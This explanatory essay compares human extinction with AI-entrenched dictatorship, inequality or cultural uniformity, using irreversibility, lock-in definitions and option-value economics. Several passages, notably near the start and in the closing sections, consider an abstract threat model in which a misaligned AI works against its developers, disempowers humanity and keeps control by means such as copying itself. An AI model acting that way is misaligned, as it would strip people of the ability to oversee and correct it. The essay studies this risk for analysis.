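# Irreversibility as a criterion for comparing AI-entrenched power with human extinction

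## The two outcomes and what "irreversible" means

Irreversibility is one of the main reasons people give for ranking human extinction above the other harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. An outcome is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if nobody who can undo it ever will. Extinction is the clearest case. Many would add a takeover by misaligned AI, in which AI acts against the intentions of its developers or users and gains enough power that they cannot stop it. But AI might also help a government or a small group hold power for a very long time, make an unequal distribution of wealth permanent, or spread a single culture worldwide. If any of these conditions could last as long as extinction, the argument from irreversibility may support ranking it near extinction.

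In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, much as electricity and the internet did, and that people and organizations will keep control of it. On this normal-technology view, catastrophes are less of a concern than systemic harms, which are large social harms that arise from many people and organizations using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor list entrenched bias and discrimination, massive job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, rising inequality, concentration of power, the erosion of social trust, a polluted information ecosystem, the decline of the free press, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and support for authoritarianism.

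If AI is a normal technology, they write, these risks are "far more important" than catastrophic ones. They argue that people and organizations use AI to advance their own interests and that AI amplifies existing instabilities, and they cite the Industrial Revolution, with its harsh working conditions and inequality, as a precedent. This reasoning doesn't depend on how long the harms would last. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" in the sense that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero, and further research could settle the question. They also think the systemic harms are unlikely to be existential, though extremely serious.

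The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and calling for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He added that most people could die, but "irreversible" in his warning describes the loss of control, which some or all of humanity might survive. For people who reason this way, irreversibility makes a loss more serious because a loss that is never repaired also harms every later generation.

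The ranking matters in practice because the remedies can conflict. Keeping the most powerful models in few hands might help contain a dangerous AI, but, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, it would also increase market concentration. Making open models widely available would reduce that concentration but might make a dangerous AI harder to contain.

### What "existential" already covers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2013 as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth prematurely, or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" to develop in desirable ways. Under this definition, which is the usual one, an existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential that leaves people alive. The comparison is therefore not between "existential" and "systemic" risks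 with only one side permanent.

Philosophers who use the term "existential catastrophe" apply it to some outcomes that humanity survives. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilization survives in a terrible form. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live very badly. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a misaligned AI that strips humanity of power, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* as people have conserved giant pandas.

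Concentrated power is therefore on both lists. Narayanan and Kapoor count it among the systemic harms, and Greaves counts its permanent and extreme form among the existential catastrophes. The two entries differ in how long the power lasts and how much damage it does. They do not differ in whether anyone survives, and the cause does not distinguish them either, since a permanent dictatorship could grow out of ordinary people and organizations using AI for their own ends.

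Bostrom's two adjectives, "permanent" and "drastic", are also separate conditions. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that makes the future 5% less valuable at every later time. That loss is permanent but, on any ordinary reading, not drastic, so it is irreversible without being existential. Greaves gives a deliberately unrealistic example of a loss that is drastic but not permanent. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, who are all tortured throughout their lives. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and by 2200 everything is back to normal. The suffering could outweigh everything that extinction would destroy, even though the world recovers. Greaves suggests that requiring permanence might usefully exclude such cases, because the catastrophes that worry people in practice lower welfare throughout the future.

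### Three tests of irreversibility

"Permanent" still needs a test, and writers on the subject apply different ones. Suppose, for example, that a ruler uses AI to take control of the whole world and abolishes elections, and that no court, army or popular movement can remove the ruler any longer. This is entrenched power, meaning control by a person, group or state that those subject to it can no longer remove. The ruler could restore elections on any day by signing a decree, but never does, and neither do the ruler's chosen successors.

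One test is whether anybody can change the state. Ord uses it when he describes lock-in as a situation in which key aspects of civilization's future are "almost impossible to change" (quoted in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in*, 2022). Read strictly, the test implies that the ruler's world does not count as locked in, because the ruler could quickly change it, but it does count if we consider only what everyone else can do. Finnveden and colleagues reject the test because it requires deciding whose abilities count and which options they have. That is even harder if the ruler hands power to an AI designed to dislike elections. Nothing outside the AI would prevent it from holding a vote, but it is unclear whether that means it *could* hold one.

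Ord's own examples raise the same problem for the test. *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions by the group Formation Research, describes his three kinds of dystopia. In an undesired dystopia, people want a different world but cannot coordinate to reach it, which fits "almost impossible to change" well. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants the existing order and imposes it on everyone else, so at least that group could end it. The ruler's world is of this kind. In a desired dystopia, people mistakenly want the world they have, and if they changed their minds, there might be no obstacle to ending it. Ord counts all three as unrecoverable, which suggests that his idea of irreversibility is broader than "almost impossible to change".

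Greaves finds a related fault in some definitions of humanity's "potential". If potential means the best future that remains possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown has destroyed hardly any of it, since an overthrow could still lead to that future. If potential means what humanity can expect when it behaves as well as it can, the ruler's world has lost almost nothing, because behaving well would include signing the decree. Greaves objects that locked-in dictatorships are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects people to behave that well, so the second definition leaves out cases it should include.

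A second test is whether those with the power to change the state will do so. It is based on an objection by the philosopher William MacAskill in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that definitions based on the impossibility of escape miss situations in which powerful people shape society a certain way and keep doing so indefinitely, even though they could change their minds. MacAskill regards these as some of the central cases that the idea of lock-in ought to cover. By this test, the unsigned decree makes no difference, and the end of elections is irreversible.

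This is the right answer for the ruler, but it is available only in hindsight. Somebody who asks on the day after the takeover has to work with probabilities. One alternative is to call a state locked in if it will very probably persist. *What is lock-in* comes close to this by defining lock-in as a feature of the world that stays stable for a long time. The pyramids of Giza meet that definition after about 4,500 years, although the paper expresses doubt that they matter to humanity's long-term future. MacAskill also sees the opposite problem, that a definition based on stability can exclude too much. A society can be trapped for good in a cycle of boom and bust without ever staying in one state.

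Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore ask a third question: how far has the range of likely outcomes shrunk? They study artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the stable institutions that someone might build with it. AGI here means AI that can do every task an institution needs at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They propose that a feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given moment if there was notable uncertainty about it before and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. They give human extinction as one example.

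Before the takeover, elections might have survived, lapsed and come back, or given way to any of several regimes. If it is now almost certain that neither the ruler nor any successor will give up power, most of those futures have become very unlikely, and the takeover was a lock-in event. If the ruler is seriously inclined to step down, many of them remain possible. Finnveden and colleagues take these probabilities from the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer who has seen the histories of millions of similar civilizations, so the people living under the regime may be wrong about their own situation. Greaves describes a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, where only the inner core knows this and everyone else keeps up a resistance that is reasonable given what they know, but hopeless.

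Greaves's preferred definition of existential catastrophe also runs on probabilities, and it adds a measure of size. Let *V* be the value of the future, *E*[*V*] its expected value before an event *C*, and *X* the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. Simplified a little, *C* is an existential catastrophe if

*E*[*V*] − *E*[*V* if *C*] > α (*E*[*V*] − *E*[*V* if *X*]),

where α is a large fraction; Greaves mentions 90% and 50% as reasonable choices. Put the expected value before the takeover at 100, the value after extinction at 0, and the value of a future under permanent one-person rule at 5. These figures are invented. If there is a 1% chance that the ruler soon restores elections and with them the old prospects, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6. The loss is 94, which passes either threshold. With an even chance of restoration the expected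 value is 52.5, the loss is 47.5, and the takeover passes neither. The ruler's *ability* to sign is the same in both cases. Only the likelihood of signing has changed.

One acknowledged drawback of the range test is that it does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current ideas for all time from a thoughtful society that has reflected at length and is unlikely to change its mind but remains open to doing so, because both narrow the range of possible futures. Lock-in by this definition is not bad in itself, and a durable guarantee of basic rights might count as a good one. It also does not have to be eternal. Finnveden and colleagues include lock-in that lasts for millions of years and then ends, for instance when civilization meets aliens.

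MacAskill accepts their definition as the best he knows, but thinks it describes a strong form of a more general phenomenon, persistent path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two. An effect is persistently path-dependent if history could easily have gone otherwise, if the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and if it predictably changes how good the future is. The pyramids fail the last condition. He thinks a global dictatorship meets all three, even though the dictator might cede power one day, because a dictator may well want to keep power and would seldom have to face opposing arguments. This is a weaker requirement than irreversibility, since an effect that might later be reversed can still change how good the future is expected to be.

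### What each outcome takes, and from whom

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent everything that later people would have experienced and made. The second loss is much larger if civilization would otherwise have lasted. Finnveden and colleagues think that life could survive for millions of years on Earth and plausibly for trillions in space. Who bears this second loss is disputed, because those later people would never exist. Greaves notes that it is unclear how bad extinction is on "person-affecting" views, which tie the badness of an outcome to the people it is bad for. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering, she writes, are less likely to count extinction as bad at all. She adds that even people who hold such views would probably regard a totalitarian takeover made possible by technology as a catastrophe.

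A takeover by misaligned AI may kill people or spare them. Either way, it brings disempowerment, the loss of humans' ability to steer the institutions and systems they live under. The AI may well go on to build a civilization for its own purposes, so how much is lost depends on how valuable that civilization would be and how long it would last.

Entrenched human power benefits the ruler and the ruler's circle, while everyone else loses any say over who governs and perhaps much more. *Beyond Existential Risk* observes that a society under a permanently stable dictator might in principle fall anywhere between the worst possible and the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. Inequality can also become entrenched without a ruler. In a growing economy, the people at the bottom might become richer in absolute terms while permanently losing bargaining power and influence.

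The loss caused by a uniform culture is the hardest of these to see. Such a culture removes ways of life and the disagreements that might have led people to discover that the prevailing values were wrong. Most of those who bear the loss are not yet born, and the people living in the culture may not feel that anything is missing. The culture could then last as long as people stayed content with it, as in Ord's desired dystopia, without anyone having to prevent change.

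## Why a loss that cannot be undone gets extra weight

A loss that cannot be undone gets extra weight for two reasons. First, it lasts longer than a temporary loss, so more people bear it. How much this adds depends on how one weighs duration against severity. Second, it takes away the chance to act on what people learn later. If two policies look equally good on today's evidence but only one is reversible, the reversible one is the better choice, because people can keep it if it turns out well and drop it if it doesn't. This extra value of keeping a choice open when one may learn something before having to make it is called option value.

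### Waiting to learn

Economists first developed this idea in the context of forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied development that permanently destroys a natural area. In their example, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein retells in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the authorities must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, before they know what each use will be worth. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should adjust the expected benefits of logging to reflect "the loss of options it entails".

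Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible option too often. This holds even for risk-neutral planners, who care only about the average result, so the extra weight on irreversible losses does not depend on an aversion to risk.

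In an example with invented numbers, a permanent step gains 10 now and later either gains another 20 or loses 30, with equal probability. Anyone who waits will learn the later outcome before having to decide.

| Choice | If it turns out well | If it turns out badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the step now | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 − 30 = −20 | 5 |
| Never take it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then take it only if the news is good | 20 | 0 | 10 |

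Planners who compare only the first two rows will take the step, since 5 is more than 0. They make the mistake Henry identified, replacing the uncertain later effect with its average of −5 and forgetting that they could find out what the effect is. Waiting is worth 10, more than either of the other options.

The result depends on the step being permanent. If people could undo it after hearing bad news, taking it now would give them the 10 at once and the 20 half the time. That would average 20, so waiting would be a mistake.

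Waiting also means giving up the 10 that the step would have yielded immediately. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the corresponding rule for a company: make an irreversible investment only when delaying it costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth. In the example, the information is worth 15 because it avoids a loss of 30 half the time. A large enough immediate benefit outweighs this option value. If the benefit were 16 instead of 10, the planners should take the step at once, even though it is permanent.

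In its account of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD uses Arrow and Fisher's more exact term, "quasi-option value", for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The prefix distinguishes it from an older sense of "option value", which is what people would pay to keep the option of visiting, say, a wilderness, even if they may never go. Writers on human extinction usually drop the prefix.

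### What the result needs

The OECD's three conditions are uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. People who argue about AI usually take the last for granted, but it is hard to meet because the information has to arrive before the decision is made. Suppose it arrives in time only with probability *p*. If it doesn't, the planners turn down the late step because its average value is −5, so waiting is worth 10*p*. That is better than acting now only if *p* is above one half.

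The value of waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's original result assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. People may learn some facts about a technology only by using it. If nobody in the example can learn anything without taking the step, waiting is worth 0 and taking the step now is worth 5.

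A small trial may do better than both. Suppose the planners can take a tenth of the step, learn from it, and then decide about the rest. They get 1 now. If the news is good, they complete the step and get 20, and if it is bad, they lose 3. The average total is 9.5, almost as much as learning for free. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models this choice for companies that adopt AI. A company can deploy a system at a cost it will not recover, wait while the technology improves, or pay less for a pilot, so that it learns something about its own operations and keeps the larger decision open.

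Economists have also found mathematical exceptions, in which the prospect of learning does not favour the more flexible choice, particularly when the decision is how much to do rather than whether to do it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

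For AI and the long-term future, the most important requirement is that whoever makes the later decision will use the information. If the later chooser in the example takes the step whatever the news, waiting leads to +20 or −30 with equal chance and no benefit beforehand, which is worth −5. Waiting has then gone from the best choice to the worst, although the information still arrives on time and the step is still permanent. If the later chooser uses the information with probability *q*, the same for good news and bad, and otherwise takes the step anyway, waiting is worth 15*q* − 5. It beats taking the step now only if *q* is above two thirds.

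Such choosers need not be malicious. Sunstein discusses a 1989 case about a US law that requires government agencies to study a project's environmental effects before starting it. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that a study may come too late once work has begun, because administrators are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have only started. The administrators would have the information and the legal power to act on it, but they would probably let the project go ahead.

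### Survive first, decide later

Option value seems to give a strong reason to put survival before everything else. Nobody today knows for certain whether the long-term future will be good, or what would make it good. If humanity survives, later generations can study the question and change course, or even choose to end civilization, whereas extinction can't be reversed. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, appeals to the option value of preserving humanity's ability to recognize what is valuable and steer the future accordingly. On this argument, even a pessimist about the future should want to prevent extinction.

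In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that there is little value in leaving the decision about settling space to later generations who know more. The option is worth much only if those generations understand morality and the world better than people do now, and are unselfish enough to give up settling space if they conclude that it would do harm. But people like that would probably settle space in a fairly good way regardless. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI, which would decide worse than people today, so the option would be missing where it matters most. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an extract from a master's thesis in philosophy, criticizes the argument for option value premise by premise and reaches the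 same conclusion.

The step in the worked example could stand for settling space. Suppose that half of all possible later choosers are wise and the other half go ahead regardless. If the wise choosers are spread evenly between the worlds where settlement would turn out well and those where it would turn out badly, waiting is worth 2.5. If they all live in the worlds where it would turn out well, they go ahead just as the reckless ones would, and nobody stops in the other worlds. Waiting is then worth −5, the same as if no one were wise. Critics of the option-value argument can therefore grant that later generations will be quite wise on average and still object that good judgment and bad prospects will seldom occur together.

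In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Lukas Gloor makes this objection on behalf of moral views that give priority to preventing very bad outcomes. Gloor argues that if thoughtful altruists who are willing to change their minds end up in control, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. People who hold these views worry that events will pass a point of no return before such altruists are in charge. Settling space could be such a point, since civilizations in different star systems might be too far apart to agree on a change of course.

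Neither objection implies that extinction would be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation, partly because later agents will probably care about many of the same things as people today and are very unlikely to value exactly what people today think is bad. They doubt only the extra weight that comes from option value.

Gloor also accepts that some option value remains. Later generations will know more and may discover new considerations, and some serious harms could still be left to prevent even after long and careful reflection. Gloor thinks option value matters a good deal to people who give substantial credence to views on which a good future would be enormously valuable, though not enough to make extinction the top priority for someone who finds such views very unlikely. The critics' contrast between wise and malicious agents also leaves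 out most societies in history, which have been neither. Many of them have corrected some of their mistakes, slowly and with great losses. In the example, waiting is still worth slightly more than never taking the step even if the later chooser uses the information only 40% of the time, in good and bad worlds alike.

The objection still changes what the argument from option value supports. The argument is a reason to keep somebody around who can and will correct mistakes, and survival is necessary for that but not sufficient. The ruler who abolished elections and never signs the decree to restore them has left humanity alive but removed most of the option to correct mistakes. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds a reason why more knowledge might not help. A dictator could choose never to learn what is truly valuable if learning it would change aims the dictator wants to keep. A contented, uniform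 culture might have the same effect unintentionally if nobody in it looked for evidence that its values were wrong.

Extinction still differs from these cases in one respect, because it leaves no people to choose. People then have no chance of correcting anything, whereas a dictator may change his mind or be succeeded by an heir with other ideas. How much this matters depends on how likely such changes are. If the chance is one in a thousand over the whole future, the dictatorship is almost as bad as extinction in terms of option value. If it is one in three, the difference is considerable.

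### Irreversible precautions

Sunstein warns that the word "irreversible" can apply to too many losses. Time runs in one direction, so every loss is irreversible in a sense, including an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but preventing that loss doesn't require a special principle. Sunstein argues that environmentalists who stress that a harm is irreversible are best understood as having one of two ideas in mind.

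Sunstein discusses two ideas about why irreversible losses deserve extra weight. The first is option value, which he thinks best fits climate change. Because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for so long, it can be worth paying to cut emissions before anyone knows how bad the damage will be. The second is that some losses are of unique things that nothing can replace, which best fits the extinction of a species. People who mourn a species of tiger don't think any sum of money would be the same sort of thing. Sunstein doesn't conclude that such goods are infinitely valuable, since people regularly trade unique goods against other things and will pay only so much to save a species or see a friend.

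Under option value, a decision maker should pay a premium to avoid an irreversible loss, and one can at least try to estimate that premium. Uniqueness affects how we should think about the loss, but it doesn't imply any particular amount. On almost any view, human extinction would destroy something unique, but so would the disappearance of a language or a way of life under a uniform culture. Sunstein's second idea, uniqueness, therefore explains why both losses seem so serious, but not which is worse.

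Precautions can also be irreversible. Cutting emissions requires investments that nobody can get back, and if it leads countries to rely more on nuclear power, it may cause other permanent harms. Sunstein writes that people often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Fisher, who had worked with Arrow on the original result, wrote of climate policy that it is unclear in the abstract whether uncertainty favours investing early, to keep the option of avoiding a catastrophe, or investing later, to keep the money until more is known. Sunstein thinks the case for acting early on climate change is stronger, but that judgement depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side, not on irreversibility alone.

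The same conflict arises when people try to prevent extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a scenario in which small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would permanently entrench authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If humanity's survival without this government is worth 100, refusing to create it is worth 99 on average and creating it is worth 95. Creating it is therefore the wrong choice in this example, even though extinction is the worst outcome.

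A temporary precaution would avoid some of this drawback. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the sensible version of the principle as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes temporary measures, such as clauses under which major treaties lapse unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. These measures would let people decide later that the precaution was a mistake.

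But flexibility is not always desirable. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew what he would do when he heard the Sirens, and Sunstein gives constitutions as another example of people giving up later choices. He calls the benefit "precommitment value", and it is large exactly when waiting provides no option value. In the worked example, if the later chooser will take the step regardless, waiting is worth −5 and ruling the step out forever is worth 0, so ruling it out is better.

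People who distrust future decision makers have a reason to make some choices permanent now, which can be dangerous. A constitution that no one can amend to allow one-person rule is a precommitment, but so is an AI that a ruler has designed to enforce the ruler's wishes forever. Both prevent later generations from doing what their makers fear. Whether a precommitment protects people or entrenches power depends on whether its makers had better judgment than the people it binds, and the makers are poorly placed to tell.

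### How fast to adopt a risky technology

The forest example involves a single decision, but countries adopt a technology such as AI gradually, one industry at a time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the argument to this case. In its model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The paper's example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that students were learning less.

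Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. It is best for a sector to adopt the new technology once

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη [ *Q*ₒ / (ρ − *g*ₒ) − (α − δ) *Q*ₙ / (ρ − *g*ₙ) ].

*Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the quality of the old and the new technology, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are their growth rates. α is how well the new technology suits the sector, δ is the damage it does there after a disaster, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is what the sector would gain per year by switching now. On the right side, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is how quickly it arrives if it does, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Together these give the yearly risk of getting trapped, and the bracket is the value lost if that happens. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero,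 making the right side zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and accelerating once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In their example, they set the initial probability of a disaster at 20%, its expected arrival at 20 years if there is one, and the chance of getting trapped at one half. After 20 years without a disaster, its probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

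Surprisingly, faster growth in a technology slows its adoption in a sector if the damage from a disaster there would exceed what the technology produces. This happens because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because delaying very large long-run gains by a few years makes little difference to their total. When the damage would be smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. Part of the delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old, so early adopters would gain almost nothing in return for the risk. With 2.6% growth, the condition above delays adoption by about 18 years even in the least dangerous sectors.

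Acemoglu and Lensman's examples of disasters include mass unemployment, disinformation that harms democracy, and cyberattacks that disrupt production. Most of these are systemic harms, so their argument for caution does not depend on extinction. They acknowledge that their method of subtracting damages from output may not suit existential risks.

They also show that companies left to themselves adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. The wrong sectors may even adopt first, since disinformation that is disastrous for democracy can be profitable for a social media platform. A tax on use could correct this if it varied by sector. Where that isn't feasible, the government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect it to take decades to spread. If they are right, society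 would get much of this time to learn without slowing adoption, although the wrong sectors could still adopt first.

In the model, society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say the case for experiments would be stronger if society also learned from using the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, drop the assumption that learning does not depend on use. In their model, a company can scale a technology up but never down, and information comes both from scaling and from the passage of time. The company gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad. It may also know things the regulator does not.

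Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result. The limit caps how far the company may scale in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose based on its own information. If a company more willing than society to take risks still stays below the cap, it probably has a reason that society would share, so the regulator should let it. Among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that the regulator never has reason to replace later. It therefore doesn't depend on a promise that a future regulator might break, though it does assume that regulators want what is good for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. With hindsight, they think the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments was premature, because more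 powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a lot.

Pausing early to learn is not always the best choice either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing AI development early with pausing for the same length of time later. What researchers learn in an early pause protects more of the development that follows. But stronger models may make safety research more productive, and findings about today's models may lose their value as the models change. Without either effect, the early pause is better. If the effects are strong enough, the later pause is better, even though development before it goes ahead without the protection an early pause would have provided.

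All of this assumes that whoever waits still has the choice afterwards, but a competitor can take that choice away. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AGI in which developers learn about safety by waiting, but each must also compare the rewards of deploying first with those of following. Suppose that two developers face the permanent step in the worked example, and that its later effects fall on both. If one waits and the other goes ahead, the one who waited forgoes the immediate 10 and still shares the later effects, which average −5.

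## How permanent extinction and takeover by misaligned AI would be

Extinction can seem uniquely permanent because it leaves no survivors to recover. Empires, religions and constitutions, by contrast, have come and gone, and it is hard to say whether the world is better or worse today because of who won a particular war 3,000 years ago. Many people who care about the very long run therefore think that the effects of anything short of extinction "wash out". *Better Futures*, the Forethought essay series that includes MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, defines an action's effects as washed out by a certain time if the action makes no predictable difference, or a negligible one, to the value of any later time.

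*Beyond Existential Risk* defines persistence skepticism as the view that the effects of everything except the end of human-originating civilization eventually fade, including those of world wars, global dictatorships and radical changes in values. A persistence skeptic can accept that a dictatorship would be terrible and last a long time. A tyranny of 10,000 years would be a horror for hundreds of generations, but it would take up only 0.01% of the history of a civilization that lasts 100 million years. If the skeptics are right, the argument from irreversibility applies to extinction but not to any systemic harm.

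For that conclusion, the effects of extinction have to last and the effects of everything else have to fade. MacAskill disputes both.

### Who might come after people

Extinction would be permanent for the people who die and the cultures that die with them. Evolution wouldn't bring humans back, either. *Paleontological Tests* (2007), a paper on whether evolution tends towards human-like intelligence, notes that extinct species do not re-evolve. The loss of civilization might not be permanent, because someone other than humans might build one.

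In his Forethought essay, MacAskill considers a case where humans die out but most other mammals survive. He thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would develop higher intelligence, cumulative culture and technology in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. Even if none did, or if all life on Earth had died, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. On these estimates, preventing human extinction would affect who occupies the region more than whether anyone does.

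The evidence on whether another technological species would evolve if humans went extinct is mixed. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022), a paper on signs of alien technology, points out that intelligence, tool use, communication and social behaviour are all common among animals. On the older "hard-steps" model, human evolution required several steps that were each very unlikely in the time available, so a repeat would be unlikely too. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no such steps, and that humans appeared when they did because Earth only gradually became habitable for each stage of evolution. *Paleontological Tests* takes the opposite side and rejects the idea, familiar from *Planet of the Apes*, that other species are waiting to take over the role humans leave vacant. Both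 sides are reasoning from one planet on which technology has evolved once, so MacAskill's percentages are matters of judgment.

A simple formula shows how much depends on them. Let the value of a future with humans be 1. Let *r* be the chance that another species on Earth rebuilds civilization, *a* the chance that aliens settle the region if no species does, and *w* the value of a replacement civilization relative to a human one. The expected long-run loss from extinction is then

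1 − *w* [1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)].

The square bracket is the chance that somebody fills the gap. The formula leaves out the value lost while the region stays empty.

| Assumptions | *r* | *a* | *w* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces humans | 0 | 0 | – | 100% |
| MacAskill's example | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| Same chances, replacements half as good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
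| The catastrophe also ruins Earth for complex life | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Replacement almost certain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1% |

In MacAskill's example, a person who distrusts long-range predictions has no reason to expect replacements to be better or worse than humans, and so sets *w* at 1. Preventing extinction is then worth 75% less than in an estimate that ignores replacements. In an online discussion, MacAskill wrote that somebody could reasonably put both chances at 90%, which gives the last row. *Better Futures* cautions that the most likely causes of the end of intelligent life on Earth would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability, which supports the second-to-last row.

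The value of *w* can also change the sign of the result. With even chances, extinction would be an improvement on average if replacements were more than a third better than humans. Anyone who thinks preventing extinction is good for the very long run is therefore assuming both that civilization is better than no civilization and that the replacements would not be much better than humans.

The discount applies only to people who add up welfare wherever it occurs, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz do in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. Someone who opposes extinction because it would kill eight billion people has the same objection whether or not aliens arrive 100 million years later. So does someone who values human languages, art and unfinished projects for their own sake, or who thinks no replacement would be worth much.

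These views differ in how much they rely on irreversibility. If the objection to extinction is only that it kills people, then extinction is the largest possible massacre, and its effect on the far future has no special role. Each death is permanent, but so are the deaths in a massacre that most of humanity survives. People who value human culture for itself, by contrast, do rely on permanence.

### An AI civilization would carry on

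The discount for replacements works differently if AI causes the extinction, because the AI would itself be the replacement. MacAskill expects that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilization, and *Better Futures* adds that this civilization would plausibly keep aliens out. The square bracket in the formula is then close to 1, so the long-run loss is about 1 − *w*. A takeover would be a permanent loss only if the AI's civilization were worse than a human one and stayed worse.

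How long humans would be out of power after a takeover depends on how long the AI could keep control. Much of what might help it do so, such as the ability to make exact copies of itself, would also help a human ruler served by loyal AI. Extinction seemed unique because it leaves nobody to recover, which is not true of a takeover if the AI spares people.

MacAskill suspects that most readers will judge the AI civilization to be worse. Maxime Riché, who has written a series of posts on replacement by aliens, gives one reason. If nobody can predict how humans and aliens would differ, their civilizations might as well be random draws from the same distribution. A misaligned AI is not a draw from that distribution, and Riché considers releasing one strongly negative. Another possible reason is that the AI might have no experiences, which could make its civilization worthless on views that value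 only experience. Both reasons may be good, but they support a prediction about how valuable a civilization will be in the far future, not about whether one will exist.

Persistence skeptics say nobody can make such predictions, so if they make an exception for AI, they need to explain why they won't make one for human regimes. MacAskill asks why it is reasonable to have a view about AI rule but not about whether a world permanently dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China. In both cases, an event this century determines who shapes civilization.

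MacAskill argues that human futures probably vary dramatically in value, even if any two of them resemble each other far more than either resembles a future run by AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a free human future is worth 100, a permanent dictatorship 40 and an AI civilization 5. An AI takeover would then lose 95 and the dictatorship 60, so the dictatorship's loss is smaller but still large.

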